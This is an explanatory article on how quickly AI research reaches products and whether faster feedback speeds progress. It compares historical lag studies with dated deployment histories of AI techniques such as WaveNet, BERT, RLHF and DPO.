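# How quickly AI research reaches deployment, and whether faster feedback speeds up progress

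## What the research-to-deployment timeline is and how its parts are measured

The research-to-deployment timeline is the series of steps by which a research result in artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a product, and experience with that product shapes the next one. Studies of earlier technologies usually found that getting from research to product took years or decades. The companies that build large AI models now release new ones weeks or months apart. This pace could mean that research reaches products much faster than before, and that AI will improve faster as a result, since a developer that sees its product fail sooner can fix it sooner.

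Release dates alone don't show whether AI research is reaching deployment faster or whether faster feedback speeds up progress. A company can release models more often while each one takes as long to build as before. It can also learn of a fault within hours and still need a year to fix it. Answering either question requires knowing the steps between research and deployment, and what period each measurement covers.

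### From a research result to the next version

The products are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text how to write new text. A new model draws on research results such as a better training method, a change to the model's design, or evidence that a larger model will perform better. Developers publish some of these results and keep others private.

The developer then produces a base model through a long first stage of training on large amounts of data. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's 2023 launch announcement for the model of that name, describes this stage as learning to predict the next word in a document. A base model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Its reply to a question may be far from what the user wanted, and it needs careful prompting to answer at all. Developers address these problems in post-training, the later training that turns a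 base model into a product. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge which outputs they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more outputs of that kind.

Testing overlaps with training. The AI developer Anthropic saves "snapshots" of a model during training and tests several of them. Anthropic also gave outside groups, including government organizations, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model with unusual hacking ability, and used their results in its risk assessment.

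A developer's own staff usually work with a model before customers see it. This internal deployment lasts weeks or months, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its staff on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. It announced the model six weeks later, on April 7. Internal deployment is now distinct enough that OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

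Once a model is released, customers' use of it generates deployment feedback, such as ratings, corrections, complaints, accepted suggestions and failures. A released model does not usually learn from this feedback by itself. OpenAI said at launch that GPT-4 "does not learn from its experience". Someone at the company has to collect the feedback, interpret it and change something, often through more training. GPT-4's safety training, for instance, used labelled examples from OpenAI's existing products. Feedback can also affect decisions about a later model without entering its training data. For example, the risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draw on experience with models already in use. A development cycle is one full round of building, testing, releasing, observing and revising.

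### Lag, interval and delay

Three measurements of this process are easy to confuse. The *research-to-deployment lag* is the time from the first public or internal research result to its first use in a product available to customers. The *release interval* is the time between consecutive model releases, either by one developer or across a stated group of developers. The *feedback delay* is the time from an action by a deployed system to the first change in the system that takes the result of that action into account.

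One measure of the timeline can fall while the others stay the same. A developer that adds a second team can halve the time between releases even if each model takes just as long to develop. Feedback delay can also fall on its own, because developers can change parts of a product other than the trained model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters that passed some requests to a weaker model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests and promised to reduce these false alarms. Adjusting such a filter doesn't require training a new base model, so users may see a fault corrected quickly even if the next model is no closer to release.

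### What GPT-4's dates show

GPT-4 has clearer dates than most models. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI stated that the model finished training in August 2022 and that the company had been testing and improving it since. "Training" here must mean training the base model, because OpenAI also reported spending six months on post-training before the launch. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, according to *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023), a survey of the period's models. The technical report came out at the same time.

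GPT-4's lag from research to deployment depends on what counts as the research result. If it is the trained base model, the lag was about seven months, or between 195 and 225 days depending on which day in August training finished. If it is the first public account of the model, the lag was zero, or arguably negative, because Microsoft confirmed on launch day that the preview of its new Bing search engine had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks.

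Measuring from when a method was developed gives a third answer. OpenAI post-trained GPT-4 with the same process it had used on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Customers already had products built with that method, so GPT-4's dates don't show how long the method took to reach them.

The seven-month figure is the most useful of these for judging how fast a laboratory turns a finished model into a product, because it follows a single model from the laboratory to the market. But it starts in August 2022, so it leaves out a lot of earlier work. In the two years before the launch, OpenAI rebuilt its training software and designed a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division, Azure. About a year before the launch, it trained GPT-3.5 as a test run and fixed the bugs this exposed.

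The figure also applies only to text. GPT-4 could accept images as well, and at launch OpenAI was preparing that feature with a single partner. OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* states that training of the image-reading version also finished in 2022. Broad access came in September 2023, at least eight months after training ended. Text and image input therefore had different lags, although OpenAI presented them as one model, and a single figure for GPT-4 leaves out the longer one.

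The release interval depends just as much on what one counts as a release. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) dates ChatGPT to November 2022, the image-reading version of GPT-4 to September 2023 and an upgraded model, GPT-4 Turbo, to November 2023. GPT-4 came about three and a half months after ChatGPT, and GPT-4 Turbo came about eight months after GPT-4. If the image feature counts as a release, those eight months become intervals of about six months and two months. OpenAI also planned to keep updating the version it offered to software developers, and promised to support the launch version for only three months. Counting those updates would shorten the interval further. Showing that releases have sped up therefore requires counting the same kinds of release in the earlier and later periods.

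Feedback delay is the hardest of the three to measure, because developers seldom report when a particular complaint led to a particular change. For GPT-4, the dates set an upper limit. OpenAI said that its six months of post-training drew on lessons from ChatGPT, which had been public for only the last three and a half of those months. Any lesson from ChatGPT that shaped GPT-4 at launch therefore took no more than three and a half months to do so, and some may have led to changes in ChatGPT itself much sooner. OpenAI had finished training the GPT-4 base model about three months before it released ChatGPT, so any lesson that required a different base model could be applied only to the next one.

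### Why frequent releases need not mean faster projects

A result from the mathematics of queues makes the difference between release interval and project length exact. It is known as Little's law, after John Little, the operations researcher who published a proof in 1961. For AI development it can be put this way:

projects in progress = rate of starting projects × average duration of a project

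*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a proof that needs only arithmetic. If N projects start and finish at a company within T days, and their durations add up to A days, then the average number of projects under way is A/T, the rate of starting is N/T, and the average duration is A/N. Multiplying N/T by A/N gives A/T. The law holds because each day a project is under way adds one to that day's count of projects and one day to that project's duration. Projects don't have to start at regular times or finish in the order they began.

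If a developer releases a model every 44 days, with 220 days of work behind each release, and every project ends in a release, it has five projects under way at any time (220 ÷ 44). If the same developer used to run one project at a time and released every 220 days, its releases now come five times as often, even though each project takes as long as before. The second row of the table shows this case. The last two rows show that the same 44-day interval also fits projects that have become much faster, and projects that have become slower.

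| Days between releases | Days of work behind each release | Projects under way |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | 220 | 1 |
| 44 | 220 | 5 |
| 44 | 88 | 2 |
| 44 | 308 | 7 |

Outsiders normally see only the first column. Anthropic's Fable models came out 84 and then 69 days apart in 2026, according to its launch announcement for Fable 5, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Those dates are consistent with shorter projects, more projects at once, or both. Developers do run projects at the same time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, refers to a model named Astra as "one of our upcoming models". A researcher needs either the number of projects or their duration to learn whether the work itself has sped up, and developers don't routinely publish either.

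Overlapping projects also affect how soon feedback reaches users. Suppose the developer with five projects learns from its latest release that something is wrong. If it can apply the lesson in the last days of post-training, the next release can include the fix, within 44 days. If it has to apply the lesson at the start of a project, it waits up to 44 days for the next start and another 220 for the release. The fix then takes 220 to 264 days to reach users, and five other versions ship without it in the meantime, even though the release interval is 44 days in both cases.

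Little's law still holds for a period that begins or ends with projects under way, but the "duration" then covers only the time spent inside that period, so a study of a single calendar year will make long projects look shorter than they are. The law also relates the three quantities without predicting how one will respond when another changes. Little described a load test in which a server slowed gently as requests came faster, then abruptly failed at around 18 requests per second. He attributed the failure to the burden of keeping track of a long queue. AI projects that compete for the same chips and staff could slow each other down in a similar way, in which case releases might become more frequent while each project took longer.

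### Release and adoption

The lag ends when a product first becomes available to customers, which can be well before most people use it. On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers with a usage cap, while outside software developers had to join a waiting list. OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained" and planned to expand access over the following months. That date is a sound one for GPT-4's first general commercial release, but it doesn't show when GPT-4 became a common tool. How widely and how soon people adopt a product depends on its price, the supply of computing power, and how long organizations take to fit it into their work.

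When a model's first release is restricted, its release date is a matter of judgment. Anthropic initially offered Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, for defending software against attack. If those partners count as customers, the model went from first internal use to release in 42 days. The general public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, 2026, 105 days after Mythos Preview's first internal use. Anthropic made clear in its system card that Fable 5 was a new model, so the longer figure measures how long a level of ability took to reach the public. Both figures are correct, but a comparison between companies or years has to use the same measure throughout.

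Adoption also affects feedback. A model that a few dozen organizations use for one purpose will draw fewer and less varied complaints than a model open to everyone. An early but narrow release may therefore shorten the lag a good deal, but the developer may learn little from it.

### The questions for the evidence

Determining whether the research-to-deployment lag has shrunk requires a start date and an end date for the same research result, measured in the same way for older and newer technologies. Explaining any decrease also requires the dates of the steps in between, because a developer might have spent less time on training or testing, or simply kept its results unpublished until launch day.

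Whether faster feedback makes AI more capable is harder to determine, because models improve for many reasons at once. A company that shortens its feedback delay may also buy more computing power in the same year. The best evidence would come from cases in which the delay changed and little else did. GPT-4's mixed results are a reason not to assume the answer either way. OpenAI reported that the model's abilities seemed to come mainly from the base model, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback did not raise its exam scores and would lower them without deliberate effort. But on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 did much better after post-training.

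## Surveys, citations and patents: how long research has taken to reach products

The historical figure that most closely measures the lag from research to deployment is about seven years, from a survey of American manufacturers by the economist Edwin Mansfield. Other well-known figures are 15, 20 or even 30 years, largely because they measure the time to a later event, such as widespread use or a rise in an industry's productivity. Comparing those longer figures with the pace of AI overstates how much has changed.

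### Mansfield's survey of manufacturers

In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, Mansfield (1991) surveyed the top research executives of 76 major US firms, randomly sampled from seven industries: information processing, electrical equipment, chemicals, instruments, drugs, metals and oil. According to the executives, about 11% of the new products and 9% of the new processes their firms introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have taken at least a year longer to develop without recent academic research.

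For these innovations, the firms reported the average time from the academic finding to the first commercial introduction. If an innovation needed several findings, the time was measured from the last one. The mean lag was 7.0 years, with a standard error of about 0.6. It ranged from 4.2 years in instruments to 9.8 in metals. In information processing, the industry nearest to AI, it was 7.0. The oil firms could not supply enough reliable dates, so the mean covers the other six industries. Some executives could only approximate their dates, though Mansfield thought the averages reasonably accurate.

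Larger firms tended to take longer. Mansfield fitted this equation to the firms' average lags:

lag in years = 5.72 + 0.38 × (1985 sales in billions of dollars) + 5.68 (for metals firms only)

For a firm outside the metals industry with $1 billion in sales, the equation gives a lag of 5.72 + 0.38, or 6.1 years. With $10 billion in sales, the lag rises to 9.5 years. The equation adds 5.68 years for metals firms, but that figure comes from a sample of only six, and Mansfield advised caution about it. The equation accounts for 30% of the variation between firms, so it predicts any single company's lag poorly. For firms with more than about $24 billion in sales, it predicts an average lag of more than 15 years, which the survey's design made impossible.

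Mansfield counted only academic research from the 15 years before an innovation reached the market, so his average lag leaves out anything slower. If three products took 4, 8 and 21 years, the true average would be 11 years, but the survey would drop the slowest product and give an average of 6. Mansfield chose the limit to be conservative, and acknowledged that some observers, particularly in the drug industry, thought 15 years was too short.

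An earlier study by Gellman had no such limit, and its average was nearly the same, at 7.2 years for innovations introduced between 1953 and 1973. Mansfield found this reassuring, but the match may be partly a coincidence. Firms with fewer than 100 employees carried out almost 60% of the innovations based on academic research in Gellman's data, while Mansfield surveyed only major firms. If small firms are quicker, as Mansfield believed, their speed could have offset the slow cases that his survey left out.

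In an update with the same main title, *Academic research and industrial innovation*, Mansfield (1998) collected similar data from 77 major firms for 1986–94 and found a significantly shorter lag. The 15-year limit, which he kept, probably does not explain the change. If more innovations had taken longer than 15 years and been left out, the share traced to recent academic research should have fallen, but it rose. So the lag was probably shrinking well before companies began selling large language models.

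### Why some lags run to two decades

Adams compared the growth of academic science with productivity in manufacturing industries in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (1990). Research took roughly 20 years to affect productivity in an industry that absorbed it directly. Academic technology took about 10 years, and science that reached an industry through other industries took about 30. A new product can't raise an industry's productivity much until many firms have bought it and learned to use it. Adams and Mansfield could therefore both be right, because the same research could reach its first customer after seven years and affect productivity after 20.

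A frequently cited figure for software comes from a 1985 study by Redwine and Riddle. They gathered case histories of technologies from the 1960s and 1970s, including the Unix operating system and structured programming, a disciplined way of organizing code. According to Pfleeger (1999), *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, they found that a technology needed 15 to 20 years to mature enough to spread through the profession at large. The average was 17 years, the fastest took 11, and the slowest took 23. Redwine and Riddle then tracked each technology's spread to 40% and then 70% of the community.

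Many people must have been using these technologies long before year 17, so 17 years is much too long an estimate of the lag from research to deployment. Pfleeger also criticized the loose definition of "technology", which grouped Unix with a US Air Force regulation.

The "tire tracks" diagram, named for its appearance, has an even later end point. The US National Research Council first published it in 1995 to show how academic and industrial research had led to new information technology industries, each with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012), the Council's report updating the diagram, refers in its preface to incubation periods of "years and even decades". The diagram was meant to show that commercial computing drew on government-funded university research, and it is good evidence of that, but it is a poor guide to typical speed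 because it includes only ideas that helped create a billion-dollar industry.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield | Last academic finding needed | First commercial introduction | 7 years on average |
| Redwine and Riddle, as recounted by Pfleeger | Formulation of the concept | Technology ready to spread widely | 17 years on average |
| Adams | Appearance of academic research | Effect on an industry's productivity | About 20 years |
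| National Research Council | Academic or industrial research | Industry with over $1 billion in revenue | Years to decades |

### What citations measure

Surveys depend on what executives remember. Citations are public, and researchers can analyze millions of them, but they are less direct evidence of when research reaches products. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams and Clemmons, 2013) measured the time between a scientific paper and the later papers that cite it. The average for 1981–99 was six years, and it was lower where firms did more research. This lag excludes any time needed to turn the citing paper into a product.

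Adams and Clemmons, who also used data from 1980 to 2010, found longer lags for more complex papers, for older fields and lines of research, and where journals took longer to publish. They found shorter lags for papers by larger teams. These results explain why lags differ between papers and fields. They don't show that the lag lengthened over the three decades, since aging fields, for instance, would lengthen it while growing teams would shorten it.

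Patents are closer to industry than papers are. US inventors have to disclose earlier work that bears on whether their invention deserves a patent, including academic papers. But patent examiners add references of their own, and a company can patent an invention that it never sells. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) cites interviews in which 36 inventors rated 44% of their patents' references to science as important or very important, and another 34% as background.

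Estimates of the delay between paper and patent differ widely. Patent applications come about six years after the articles they directly cite, according to Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern University's business school. *ResearchFlow*, an analysis of 3.5 million papers and 2 million patents in computer science, found that topics typically appear in academic papers 6.6 years before they appear in industrial patents. The European Research Council found an average of 3.7 years for its own projects, as reported in Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023). Cao and colleagues found a delay of 10.5 years for research on human-computer interaction.

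Part of the gap between 3.7 and 10.5 years arises because the European Research Council counted forward from research to patents, which makes lags look short. It started with projects funded between 2007 and 2016. A patent had less than eight years to cite a paper from 2015 before the results came out, so the study could not record a ten-year lag for that paper. Patents had cited 40% of the projects, and the average left out the rest.

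Cao and colleagues measured the age of the papers cited in patents. The median age rose from about 5 years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 years in 2014, which they took as a sign that research and practice may not be well connected. Some of this rise was inevitable because their collection of papers begins in 1980. The oldest paper they could count for a 1989 patent was nine years old, compared with 34 years for a 2014 patent.

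As a further check, they looked only at the newest paper each patent cited, and its age also rose, from less than 5 years to around 10 by 2011, before falling slightly. The same objection applies, because the patents cited an average of only 2.3 of these papers each, and the newest was often the only one or one of two. But the number of new papers was growing quickly, which should have made citations more recent. CHI, the field's main conference, published 74 papers in 1982 and 1,200 in 2018. Some of the slowdown may therefore be real, but the study can't show how much.

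### Allowing for papers that nobody has used yet

Most papers have not appeared in a patent. *Measuring how computer science research translates into innovation and development* (*EPJ Data Science*, 2025) covers 200,000 papers from 1980 to 2022 in AI, computer vision, natural language processing and three other areas of computing. On average, 7.1% of the papers had reached a patent and 11.6% had reached a code repository, an online collection of a program's files. An average lag based only on the papers that had reached one would be too short, because it would leave out papers whose first use is still to come.

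The researchers dealt with this by using survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. In this case a paper "survives" for as long as no patent or repository has used it. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, applied a standard version, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, to a similar collection of papers. It estimates the share of papers still unused *t* years after publication:

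S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … , with one factor for each time up to *t* at which papers are used for the first time

In each factor, *d* is the number of papers first used at that point, and *n* is the number still unused and under observation just before. Researchers count a recent paper in *n* for as long as they can follow it, then drop it without treating it as either used or never used.

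In a hypothetical sample of 100 papers, 50 are old enough to follow for ten years and 50 for only two. In year 2, patents cite five papers from each group. The other 45 recent papers can't be followed any further, which leaves 45 older papers that no patent has cited yet. Patents cite 18 of these in year 8 and three more in year 10.

| Years since publication | Uncited papers under observation (n) | First patent citations (d) | Estimated share still uncited |
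|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 45 | 18 | 0.90 × (1 − 18/45) = 0.54 |
| 10 | 27 | 3 | 0.54 × (1 − 3/27) = 0.48 |

For the 31 papers that patents cited, the average lag was 6.3 years. For all papers, including those not yet cited, the estimated median lag is ten years, when the share still uncited first falls below half. This estimate assumes that patents would go on to cite the recent papers at the same pace as the older ones.

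After this kind of correction, the 2025 study found lags of 10 to 15 years for patents, and about 5 years for repositories in computer vision and natural language processing. The longer lag for patents makes sense because a patent requires a legal application and an examination, while a programmer can put code online the day the paper appears. The study also found that publishing code with a paper is becoming the norm.

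The patent figure is less informative about current AI than it looks. Researchers can observe a ten-year lag only in papers that are at least ten years old, so any such lag reported in a 2025 study has to come from work published by 2015. If newer papers are reaching patents faster, anyone who assumes they will behave like older ones will miss the change.

Septiandri and colleagues studied 1,747 newer papers, published from 2015 to 2022, on responsible AI, which includes topics such as fairness, privacy and explainability. These papers took about one year to reach a repository and more than eight years to reach a patent (the paper's abstract gives "up to 8 years"). The patent figure is a lower limit because the study covered papers from 2015 onward and patents only to 2022, so it could not observe a longer lag. The figure is therefore compatible with the 10 to 15 years in the larger study.

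The one-year figure for repositories needs more caution. Septiandri and colleagues marked the point at which half the papers would have reached a repository, and the lags they report are consistent with measuring to that point. Among papers on privacy, explainability and sustainability, between 52% and 55% had reached one. The share was 47% for fairness and 42% for accountability, and the study reports that the process can take more than five years for these two topics. If slightly fewer papers get used, the reported lag can apparently rise from one year to more than five, even if the papers that do get used are equally quick.

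Before filtering for topic and date, the researchers also added 57,754 papers to their collection because code for them was already public. This would make responsible-AI research look quicker to reach repositories than it is. The drop from five years to one is therefore weak evidence that AI research has sped up.

### Comparing these figures with model releases

None of these figures is directly comparable with the weeks or months between today's model releases, because a release interval doesn't start with a research result. The seven months from GPT-4's trained base model to its launch do end with a product, but Mansfield would have measured from an earlier point, the last academic finding that the model needed. Comparing his seven years with GPT-4's seven months would suggest a twelvefold acceleration, but much of that would come from leaving out the time between the finding and the trained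 model.

Patents are a particularly poor measure of how quickly recent AI research reaches products. Septiandri and colleagues put the usual time from filing to grant at 24 to 30 months, and applications take 18 to 36 months to enter public databases, according to *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis* (2026). In December 2026, most applications filed since mid-2025 would still be missing from those databases. At the pace of Anthropic's Fable releases, a developer could release at least six models in 18 months. Companies also change their patenting strategies, as IBM did in 2020 when it moved its focus away from patent leadership. A fall in patents citing AI papers could therefore reflect a change in legal strategy, even if products were arriving as fast as before.

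Repositories avoid most of these delays, and they matter to AI developers, who build on public code. But a repository may contain only the researchers' own demonstration and have no customers. If an idea takes five years to reach a repository, it could take longer to reach a product, or a company could have privately put it into a product before anyone published code.

Mansfield's seven-year average is the best baseline because it measures the time to first commercial introduction. However, it covers only innovations that succeeded, depended on academic work and arrived within 15 years. A fair comparison would track particular AI techniques from the first research result to the first product, including the slow ones.

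## From paper to product: dated histories of AI techniques

Some well-known AI techniques reached a commercial product about a year after the first paper, compared with the seven years Mansfield found for American manufacturers. Others took five to eight years. The table lists nine techniques in order of their first papers. Each lag is an upper limit, because another company may have used the technique earlier without announcing it.

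| Technique | What it does | First paper | Documented product | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural machine translation | Translates a whole sentence with one neural network | 2014 | Google Translate, September 2016 | About 2 years |
| Diffusion | Makes images by learning to remove noise | March 2015 | DALL·E paid beta, July 2022 | 7 years 4 months |
| WaveNet | Generates speech as raw sound | September 2016 | Google Assistant, October 2017 | 13 months |
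| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Trains a model on people's preferences | June 2017 | text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 years 5 months |
| Probability density distillation | Trains a fast imitation of WaveNet | November 2017 | Google Assistant, October 2017 | Minus 7 weeks |
| BERT | Interprets a word from the words on both sides of it | October 2018 | Google Search, October 2019 | 12 months |
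| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Trains on preferences without a separate reward model | May 2023 | Mistral AI's developer platform, December 2023 | 7 months |
| Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) | Rewards answers that beat others to the same question | February 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 3 months |
| Muon | Makes each training step more effective | December 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 7 months |

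### A fast case: WaveNet

WaveNet, a model from Google's laboratory DeepMind, generates speech one sample (a single measurement of the sound wave) at a time. *WaveNet* (van den Oord and Dieleman, 2016), which announced the model on September 8, 2016, reported that it closed more than half of the gap between the best existing computer speech and human speech. But each sample depended on the ones before it, so a computer couldn't generate them all at once. DeepMind later said that early versions took hours to produce one second of audio.

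Better programming made WaveNet faster, but not fast enough for the product. In *Parallel WaveNet*, van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017) timed an efficient implementation of the original design at 172 samples per second on one graphics chip. The product's voice needed 24,000 samples per second of speech, so generating one second would have taken about 140 seconds (24,000 ÷ 172). Other researchers had made WaveNet run in real time, but only by shrinking the network so much that the speech sounded far worse.

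The DeepMind team got around this by training a second network, the "student", to imitate a finished WaveNet, the "teacher". The student turns random noise into a whole stretch of speech at once, and the teacher scores the result. This works because WaveNet is slow only when it generates speech. Given a complete recording, it can score every sample in parallel. Training reduces the difference between the student's probability distribution, P_S, and the teacher's, P_T:

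D(P_S‖P_T) = H(P_S, P_T) − H(P_S)

The first term is large when the student produces sounds to which the teacher assigns low probability. The second term measures how varied the student's output is, and subtracting it keeps the student from producing only the single most probable sound. A student trained with this formula alone still whispered, so the team added a penalty for speech whose power didn't match that of a human voice.

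The student model produced more than 500,000 samples per second, enough to make one second of speech in about a twentieth of a second. *High-fidelity speech synthesis with WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and Babuschkin, 2017) reports that listeners gave the student and teacher models the same score, 4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.19 for the best alternative. Getting the new model onto the Assistant's servers took "an equally significant engineering effort" by other Google teams.

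van den Oord and Walters (2017), in *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant*, announced the product on October 4, 2017, 391 days after the original announcement. DeepMind presented the distillation method on November 22, seven weeks after it had reached customers. That is why the table has a negative lag. A product can come out before the paper that explains how it works.

### A slow case: training on human preferences

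Reinforcement learning from human feedback took about five times as long as WaveNet. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, developed it for tasks that people can judge more easily than they can specify. People compare two attempts at a task, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. It gives each attempt a score, r, and the scores determine the prediction:

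probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two attempts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores two points higher, its chance is 88%. Further training then steers the system toward high-scoring attempts. In 2017, collecting 5,000 judgments took about five hours of human labour, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage.

The 2017 experiments used video games and simulated robots. OpenAI had no language product to improve until June 2020, when it opened its API, a service that lets other companies' software use its models. Meanwhile, its researchers tried the method on summarizing short texts and then whole books.

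OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company adapted the method to GPT-3, its language model at the time. Paid workers wrote example answers to customers' prompts, then ranked several of the model's own answers. OpenAI used both to train a set of models called InstructGPT. The workers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. The new training made the model worse at some academic language tests, but mixing in a little of GPT-3's original training data mostly solved this.

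The long delay probably happened because the method needed a capable language model and customers who wanted to give it instructions, and OpenAI had neither in 2017. Computing power and data don't explain the delay, because the extra training used less than 2% of what had gone into the base model.

The end date is hard to fix. OpenAI put an early InstructGPT on its API as a beta in January 2021, and made the models the default on January 27, 2022. Those dates give lags of 3 years 7 months and 4 years 7 months. But OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the deployed models used a "slightly different training method" from the one in its research. In a later index of its models, it described text-davinci-002, from 2022, as trained to imitate answers that people had rated highly, which doesn't involve a reward model to guide reinforcement learning. The next version, text-davinci-003, did use a reward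 model, and came out days before ChatGPT. OpenAI (2022) confirmed at ChatGPT's launch that the chatbot also used reinforcement learning from human feedback. The table uses this strictest end date.

### Techniques that had a product waiting

Neural translation, WaveNet and BERT each improved a service that Google already ran, and each took one to two years to deploy. Diffusion and human-feedback training had no existing service to improve and took more than five years. Whether such a service existed explains the lags from 2014 to 2018 better than the publication dates do.

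Google Translate had used an older method for ten years before the neural version arrived. Early neural systems compressed a whole sentence into one internal state, and they failed on long sentences. Attention, a technique from 2014, gave the network access to its record of every word. Google didn't start its neural project until September 2015, according to *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google* (Schuster, 2017). The team expected to need three years and took 13.5 months. Over one two-month period, it cut the time to translate a sentence from 10 seconds to 0.2 by using better algorithms and Google's own chips.

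In *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, Le and Schuster (2016) announced the first launch on September 27, 2016. It covered Chinese to English, which accounted for about 18 million translations a day. Schuster's 13.5 months apparently run to November, when the system covered eight languages. So about half of the two-year lag passed before the project began, and faster engineering could not have shortened that half.

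In *BERT*, Google researchers Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported that their language model, BERT, achieved record results on eleven language tasks. A year later, on October 25, 2019, Google announced that it was adding BERT to its search engine (Abril, 2019, *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How*). According to Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before*, BERT helped with one in ten English searches in the US, and some of the models needed so much computing power that Google for the first time used its latest AI chips to serve search results.

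Diffusion took longer to reach a product. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues gradually destroyed the structure in data by adding noise, and trained a model to reverse the process. A model trained this way can turn pure noise into a new picture. But no large commercial service was already making pictures from written descriptions and in need of a better method, so OpenAI had to create a market for the paid beta it announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022).

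The three most recent techniques were even easier to deploy because they change only how a developer trains a model. *La plateforme*, from the French company Mistral AI, lists DPO among the methods used for the company's first commercial models, which Mistral labels "2312" for December 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, introduced GRPO in its paper *DeepSeekMath* and used it in DeepSeek-V2 three months later. GRPO's better-known use, in DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, came in January 2025. The researcher Keller Jordan described Muon in December 2024, but it needed an extra fix to keep training stable before Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, could use it at the scale of Kimi K2.

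The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, estimates that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. After that there is often a "gold rush", with major new tweaks to the same idea about every six months. DPO, GRPO and Muon are tweaks in this sense, so it is fairer to compare their short lags with those of BERT and other earlier improvements to existing products than with diffusion's.

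### Is the lag really falling?

The three techniques published since 2023 took seven months or less to reach a product. Excluding the negative lag, the five older ones took a year or more. But a table like this would suggest acceleration even if deployment had not sped up.

Recent techniques look faster partly because the slow ones have not reached products yet, just as patents have yet to cite some recent papers. Muon is two years old in December 2026. If a technique published in the same month as Muon takes as long as diffusion did, it will reach a product in April 2032. Counting only products that appeared within two years of a technique's publication removes this bias. Three of the five older techniques met that limit (neural translation only just), as did all three recent ones. But the recent techniques are in the table because they reached products, so their success was guaranteed.

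These histories leave out techniques that failed. A larger collection has the same problem if its compilers also choose the successes. *The Deployment Atlas*, from gentic.news, covers 49 techniques that its compilers picked for being "foundational".

The lags in the Atlas also depend on the choice of product. The longest is nine years, from the first paper on sparse mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each word, to Kimi K2.6 in 2026. But Kimi K2.6 was a late user of the technique. One of Mistral's first commercial models used it in December 2023, less than seven years after the paper. The Atlas's shortest lag, 583 days, is longer than those for WaveNet, BERT and DPO.

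The choice of first paper can shift a lag by even more. The Atlas lists the 2017 paper on human preferences and OpenAI's March 2022 paper on InstructGPT as separate techniques. ChatGPT followed the first by five years and five months and the second by eight months. The lag for diffusion also depends on which paper is chosen. Latent diffusion, a version from December 2021, needs less computing power because it works on compressed images. It led to the image generator Stable Diffusion, released publicly on August 22, 2022 (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*). That lag was eight months, compared with more than seven years from the original diffusion paper to DALL·E.

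Companies' own histories don't settle these questions. The earliest diffusion paper listed in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) is from April 2021, which would give DALL·E a 15-month lag. It also dates the paid beta to June 2022, although OpenAI announced the beta on July 20.

Ambiguity about when a technique began could by itself create an apparent trend toward shorter lags. The table dates diffusion from its first paper but gives DPO its own start date, even though DPO is also a way of training on human preferences. Counted from the 2017 paper, DPO's lag would be six and a half years, longer than the one the table gives for human-feedback training. The dated histories therefore show that some AI techniques now reach customers within months, but not that the typical technique gets there sooner than it did ten years ago.

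### Secrecy and late publication

Measuring the lag from a paper's publication also understates it when researchers delay publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. If researchers there got a result in January and the company shipped it in December, the measured lag would be 11 months with immediate publication, five months with a six-month embargo, and zero with publication on launch day.

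Secrecy can also make a lag look longer. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's design and training method, so outsiders can't tell which published techniques first reached customers through that model. If GPT-4 used a published technique in March 2023 and another company announced a product using it a year later, the documented lag would be a year too long. A method that a company uses but never publishes has no measurable lag.

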